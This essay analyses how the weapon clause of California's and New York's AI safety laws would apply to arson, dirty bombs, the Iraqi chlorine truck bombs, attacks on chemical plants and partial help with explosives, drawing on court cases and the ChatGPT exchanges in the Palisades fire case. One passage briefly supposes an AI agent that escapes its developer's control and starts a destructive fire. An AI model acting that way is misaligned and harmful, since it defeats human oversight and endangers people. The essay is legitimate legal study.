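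The Palisades fire in Los Angeles in January 2025 killed 12 people and destroyed almost 7,000 structures, according to Bloomberg Law's *LA Residents Recall Fire at Jury Selection for Accused Arsonist* (2026). It would also have had to seriously injure at least 39 others to pass the casualty threshold. An average loss of only about $145,000 per structure would pass the property threshold, and that is very little for a house in Pacific Palisades. The cost given in the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Man Accused of $37 Billion LA Fire Is Innocent, His Lawyer Says* (2026) is 37 times the property threshold.

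A fire in one building is less likely to qualify. The Justice Department charged Chamel Abdulkarim with arson for allegedly lighting pallets of paper goods and starting a fire in a huge distribution centre in Ontario, California. The fire caused about $500 million in damage, half the AI laws' threshold.

A court might not count several fires set by one arsonist as a "single incident", but this probably wouldn't be a problem in the Palisades case. Investigators concluded that the fire began as a smaller one on 1 January, which firefighters thought they had put out. It smouldered in the roots of dense vegetation until strong winds revived it on 7 January. The investigators treated the two as essentially the same fire, and a court could reasonably do so too.

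### ChatGPT in the Palisades arson case

On 20 November 2026, a federal jury convicted Jonathan Rinderknecht, a former resident of the area, on two counts over the Palisades Fire. His first trial ended with a deadlocked jury. Paoletto (2026), in *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire*, reports that he faces between 5 and 40 years in prison.

The case has become associated with AI because he used ChatGPT, but prosecutors did not accuse the chatbot of helping him in their original complaint. ATF's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), which includes an affidavit by an investigator at the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, describes three exchanges:

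- In July 2024 he asked for a "dystopian painting" that included a burning forest and a crowd fleeing from it, and ChatGPT produced an image.
- In November 2024 he told ChatGPT that he had burned a Bible and felt "so liberated".
- On 1 January 2025, while on the phone to the emergency services about the fire, he asked whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start one. ChatGPT answered "Yes" and explained why.

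The investigator thought the defendant asked the last question to create evidence for an innocent explanation. The other two exchanges are at most evidence of the defendant's state of mind. The complaint does not allege that ChatGPT helped him plan or start the fire. Jurors at the first trial heard that ChatGPT had told him some of the images he wanted were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026).

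The fire didn't involve a sophisticated weapon either. The affidavit gives the cause as an open flame, "likely a lighter", and Rinderknecht's lawyer said that at the retrial prosecutors also suggested a cigarette as a possible cause. Paoletto mentions an "incendiary device", but the affidavit uses "incendiary" in the fire investigator's sense of a fire that someone set on purpose. The charges were arson and destroying property by fire, so the courts had no reason to consider what counts as a chemical weapon.

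The Palisades fire shows how much damage a fire can do, but not how the weapon clause would apply to AI help. Lighting dry brush takes no expertise, so most advice about it could not be "expert-level assistance", and the exclusion for public information would cover much of the remaining advice.

A model could give an arsonist better help than that. If it designed an incendiary device, that would count as help in creating a weapon under the broad reading. If it only worked out when and where a fire would spread furthest, even the broad reading might not cover its help, because the advice doesn't help anyone create a weapon, and lighting a hillside is not obviously "releasing" one.

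The definition's branch on unsupervised conduct also omits arson from its list of crimes. If an AI agent started a fire that destroyed $10 billion worth of empty buildings and hurt nobody, that branch would apply only if the agent did it through a cyberattack or also committed one of the listed crimes. The branch on evading control could still apply if the agent had escaped its developer's or user's control.

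## Devices that combine explosives with toxic, radioactive or nuclear material

A developer that adopts the narrow reading still can't ignore explosives, because some chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons contain conventional explosive. Help with the explosive can therefore count as help with a weapon that the weapon clause covers.

### Dirty bombs

A dirty bomb uses conventional explosive, rather than a nuclear explosion, to scatter radioactive material. It is a radiological weapon because its purpose is to expose people or places to radiation, and section 11417 of California's Penal Code classifies it as one. According to FindLaw, the section also covers any "act or container" designed to release radioactive material as a weapon without an explosion. A device can therefore be a radiological weapon whether or not it contains explosive.

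A dirty bomb's radiation may do less immediate harm than its blast. The Congressional Research Service (2002) describes radiological weapons as useful mainly for making an area unusable, by forcing people to evacuate and clean it up. If a dirty bomb killed 60 people with its blast and contaminated a few streets, it would still meet the AI laws' casualty threshold, which counts all deaths from the incident, regardless of which part of the weapon caused them. Without the radioactive material, the same bomb would still kill 60 people but would fall outside the weapon clause on the narrow reading.

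Contamination could also meet the $1 billion property threshold. An owner could reasonably call an office tower damaged if nobody may enter it because of contamination, even if the structure is intact. The cost of housing evacuated people is harder to count toward the threshold because it is neither damage to property nor loss of property.

A bomb with only a harmless trace of radioactive material is harder to classify. Section 2332h, the federal law on radiological devices, covers a weapon "designed or intended" to release radiation at a dangerous level. The bomb could fit that wording if the bomber wrongly believed the trace was dangerous, but probably would not if the bomber knew it was harmless and wanted only to cause panic. The AI laws have no such test, but a court would have good reason to apply a similar one, because otherwise a trace of radioactive material would make any truck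 bomb a radiological weapon.

### Explosives inside nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon can depend on conventional explosive to start the nuclear reaction. Under California's definition, it is still a nuclear weapon if it is designed to cause a nuclear yield.

The definition refers to design, so a device designed to produce a nuclear yield is still a nuclear device if it fails to produce one. If the failed device scatters its radioactive contents, it may also meet the definition of a radiological weapon. The weapon clause names both nuclear and radiological weapons, so a developer would not avoid the clause by arguing that the device was one rather than the other.

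Explosive parts made for a nuclear weapon have few other uses, so help with them is fairly clearly help in creating a nuclear weapon. But a dirty bomb may use the same explosive as an ordinary bomb.

The main doubt in the nuclear case is whether the risk is "material", as both laws require. If a user has no prospect of getting nuclear material, even excellent advice on the explosive is unlikely to lead to a nuclear weapon. The user might still build an ordinary bomb, but the narrow reading doesn't cover ordinary bombs. The risk is much more serious if the user works for a government or a well-funded group that might obtain nuclear material.

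### The chlorine bombs in Iraq

In 2006 and 2007 al-Qaeda in Iraq attacked soldiers, police and civilians with vehicles carrying explosives and chlorine. Arms Control Law's *Chlorine* (2014), a blog post based largely on press reports, describes an isolated attempt in October 2006 and almost 20 attacks in the first half of 2007. The Taipei Times (2007) reported that UN inspectors had counted at least 10 by early June 2007 and said such attacks had killed tens of people and injured hundreds.

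The blasts seem to have caused all the deaths. On 28 January 2007 a lorry bomb in Ramadi killed 16 people, all of them in the blast. On 16 March another bomb killed eight people near Fallujah. The US military's *Scores of Iraqi Civilians Injured in Terrorist Chlorine Gas Attack* (2007) reports that about 350 civilians and six coalition force members needed treatment for chlorine exposure after that day's attacks. The blog post concludes that chlorine killed nobody and caused no major injuries in the whole campaign. *Iraq the fear factor in chlorine bombs* (2007), from the risk intelligence firm RANE, judged the bombs much less effective than ordinary car bombs at causing mass casualties.

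The evidence is less clear for the deadliest attack, a market bombing in Abu Sayda on 15 May that killed 32 people. A hospital official reported symptoms of chlorine poisoning, but a US military spokesman denied that the attackers had used chlorine.

The head of the OPCW nonetheless treated the campaign as chemical warfare. Pfirter (2007), in *OPCW Director-General Condemns the Chlorine Attacks in Iraq*, called on governments to declare the use of "poison gas" unacceptable. A month later, he and a British minister agreed that the bombings violated international norms against using toxic chemicals as weapons, according to the OPCW (2007). These were political statements, not legal rulings, and Iraq had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the statements match the treaty's definition, under which the chlorine alone was a chemical weapon once the insurgents intended to harm people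 with it.

The treaty classifies each ingredient separately, so the explosive and the chlorine in the trucks should be considered separately, even if, as one might object, the trucks would have killed just as many people carrying water instead of chlorine. A high-explosive shell falls outside the treaty's definition because it would work as well with a non-toxic filling. Explosive is likewise useful to a bomber whether or not it is poisonous. The insurgents added chlorine because it is poisonous, even if they mainly wanted to frighten people, as the blog post argues. Fear was also the aim in the Albany mercury case.

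Under the AI laws, most of the people treated for chlorine exposure would not count towards the casualty threshold, because their injuries were not serious. If the Abu Sayda bomb did contain chlorine, a similar attack would meet the threshold as long as at least 19 of the roughly 50 injured people were seriously hurt. The blast would have caused nearly all the casualties that counted, but, oddly, they would count only because the bomb also carried chlorine.

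The case of Todd Fries confirms that a device can be both a bomb and a chemical weapon. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his chemical weapon conviction on 30 March 2015, according to Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Fries* (2015). In its opinion, the court called the devices "chlorine bombs".

Fries also argued that prosecutors had to prove an attack on federal property. The judges disagreed because that is only one of several alternative grounds for federal jurisdiction, as Justia's *United States v. Fries* (2015) explains. The decision is less helpful on devices like the Iraqi ones, since the danger from Fries's bombs came from the gas and not from a large blast.

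### Attacks on chemical plants

An attacker can also release a toxic chemical by setting off an ordinary bomb where a company stores it, without building a chemical device. This case is harder to classify because the bomb contains nothing meant to poison anyone, and the company holds the chemical for a lawful purpose.

In 1997 the FBI arrested four people who planned to blow up a natural gas processing plant in Texas and believed the explosion would release a large amount of hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) includes the plot among its cases. The Council on Foreign Relations also lists bombing a chemical plant as a way to stage a "chemical attack". But the UK Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack on chemicals infrastructure* classifies this risk as a "conventional attack on infrastructure". None of these sources interprets a statute, so their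 labels are only weak evidence of what a court would decide.

California's criminal code is clearer. Its rule on industrial chemicals released as a weapon would cover a plot like the Texas one if the attackers carried it out in California and wanted the gas to hurt people. The word "release" also fits, since the gas moves from a closed tank into the open air.

Under the Convention, a chemical's status depends on its intended purpose. The company and the attacker have different purposes, and the attacker's should matter once the attack begins. The OPCW's examples of chemical weapons include items with peaceful civilian uses "when used or intended for chemical weapons use". A man who blows open a cylinder of chlorine where it stands uses the gas to poison people, just as he would if he stole the cylinder and opened it in a station, though a developer could object that he never possesses the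 gas.

The two tests lead to different results when the stored chemical is dangerous mainly because it burns. In 1999 federal agents arrested two militia members over an alleged plan to blow up propane tanks near Sacramento. A prosecutor could argue that blowing up the tanks would be an intentional release of hazardous material under California's rule, which does not require the harm to come from poisoning. Under the Convention, a propane explosion would not be a chemical attack, because the victims would die from fire and blast. The National Academies also include this plot among their cases, but the two men were accused of planning to use cyanide as well.

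The tests are also hard to apply when an attacker wants to destroy a plant and merely expects gas to escape. *Israel Iran tensions expose a blind spot in global chemical nonproliferation*, from the Pakistani research institute CISS, criticises the Convention for relying on intent, since commanders who attack such sites can anticipate toxic emissions. The criticism is fair, but it implies that the present definition may not cover these attacks.

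Evidence of intent may be indirect. During Croatia's war of independence, Serb forces repeatedly attacked a petrochemical plant next to Kutina, a town of 40,000 people. *Collateral damage estimates and the acceptability of attacks on industrial sites*, by CEOBS, a charity that studies the environmental effects of war, reports a belief that the aim was to kill civilians. The purpose test would favour calling the plant's chemicals weapons only if the attackers meant to kill with toxic fumes rather than with shells or fire.

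The weapon clause is also hard to apply to a storage tank, because it covers the release of a *weapon*, not simply of a chemical, and a tank is not a weapon in ordinary speech. Congress made a similar distinction in the U.S. Code's section on nuclear terrorism, section 2332i. That section covers someone who uses radioactive material or a device, and separately covers someone who damages a nuclear facility in a way that releases radioactive material, so Congress apparently did not assume that attacking a facility was the same as using a device.

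The clause probably still covers an attack on a plant if the attacker wants to poison people. The attacker's purpose makes the gas a weapon, and the bomb releases it. Chief Justice Roberts's example of a poisoned city water supply in *Bond* suggests that an ordinary product can become a chemical weapon when someone uses it to poison many people. California's instruction to construe SB 53 liberally could matter in a case this close. New York's Penal Law definition has no exception for peaceful purposes, so on a literal reading the chlorine in the tank was a chemical weapon even before the attack.

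If the clause covers the attack, expert help with the bomb counts as helping to *release* a chemical weapon, even though nobody has created one in the usual sense.

### Help with only the explosive part

The weapon clause covers "assistance in the creation" of a weapon and does not require help with every part. A model that gives expert help with the explosive in a dirty bomb would therefore be assisting in the bomb's creation, even if the user obtains and adds the radioactive material without the model's help.

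Federal law is more explicit that help with any part of a chemical weapon counts. Section 229(a)(2) of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly assist someone "in any way" to make or use one. The AI laws lack that phrase, but their term "expert-level" limits the quality of the help, not which part of the weapon it concerns.

Congress sometimes names components. Section 2332g, on missiles that home in on aircraft, covers "any part or combination of parts" designed for making one. Section 2332h, which Congress passed in the same Act, has no such wording for radiological weapons. A developer could point to this difference, but it does not help much, because section 2332g makes it a crime to *possess* a part. Someone who helps to make a part can be helping with the finished weapon even if the part is not itself a weapon.

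However, the explosive must be part of a weapon that the clause names. In 2004, Demetrius Van Crocker tried to get sarin and C4, a plastic explosive, from an undercover FBI agent. If a chatbot had given someone like him expert help with the C4 alone, whether the clause applied would depend on how he planned to use it. Help with a charge for spreading the sarin would count as help with a chemical weapon, but help with a separate bomb would not, even if he stored the two together.

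Help with the explosive part of a device can meet the definition even when help with the toxic part does not. The definition requires the developer's handling of the model to contribute materially to the deaths, injuries or damage. In an attack like the ones in Iraq, the blast caused the deaths, so a model that had helped only with the chlorine might have contributed nothing to them. If the model had instead helped only with the explosive, it would have contributed to all the deaths and also helped to create a chemical weapon.

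A developer still cannot ignore help with the chlorine, because catastrophic risk is about harm that might happen, and a future attack with the same gas might kill many people. But when reviewing a past attack, the developer would have to identify which part its model helped with and which part did the harm.

### Users who hide their purpose

A user who wants help with a dirty bomb has a reason not to mention the radioactive material. The model may receive only questions about explosives, similar to those from someone planning an ordinary bombing or a legitimate demolition job.

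Jarrett William Smith, an American soldier, gave an undercover FBI employee instructions for making napalm and a device that would produce chlorine. He pleaded guilty to two counts under section 842(p), which, like most criminal laws on helping with weapons, requires some knowledge or intent. Because that section also covers explosives and destructive devices, prosecutors did not have to decide whether napalm was a chemical weapon. On the narrow reading of the AI laws, if a model gave the same instructions, only those for the chlorine device would count as help with a chemical weapon.

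An exporter's knowledge also matters under the Convention. In a reply to a reader, JP Zanders of Arms Control Law wrote that exporting chlorine would be a major violation if it were clear that the recipient would use it as a weapon. A rule without that condition would endanger the ordinary trade in chlorine, which waterworks depend on.

The weapon clause has no such condition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, which requires only that the model provide the assistance, and the New York wording is the same. A developer could reasonably argue that, in ordinary English, nobody "assists in the creation" of a weapon without knowing that there is a weapon. But it would be odd to make the clause depend on a model's knowledge, and judges in both states are reluctant to add conditions that the legislature left out. A knowledge condition is also less necessary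 because neither law penalises a developer merely for having a model that gave such help.

A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable, so it matters what the developer could foresee. This requirement applies to the general risk, not to a particular conversation. A developer need not know that one user has stolen radioactive material, as long as it could foresee that someone might seek help with a dirty bomb while hiding the purpose. The risk is harder to foresee when the questions are ones that thousands of quarry engineers might ask, and easier when they are about scattering a material over a wide area.

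What a developer knows also affects when it must report an attack, because both states start their deadlines based on what it has learned. Under the narrow reading, a developer whose records contain only questions about explosives may have no reason to report until investigators announce that the bomb also contained radioactive material.
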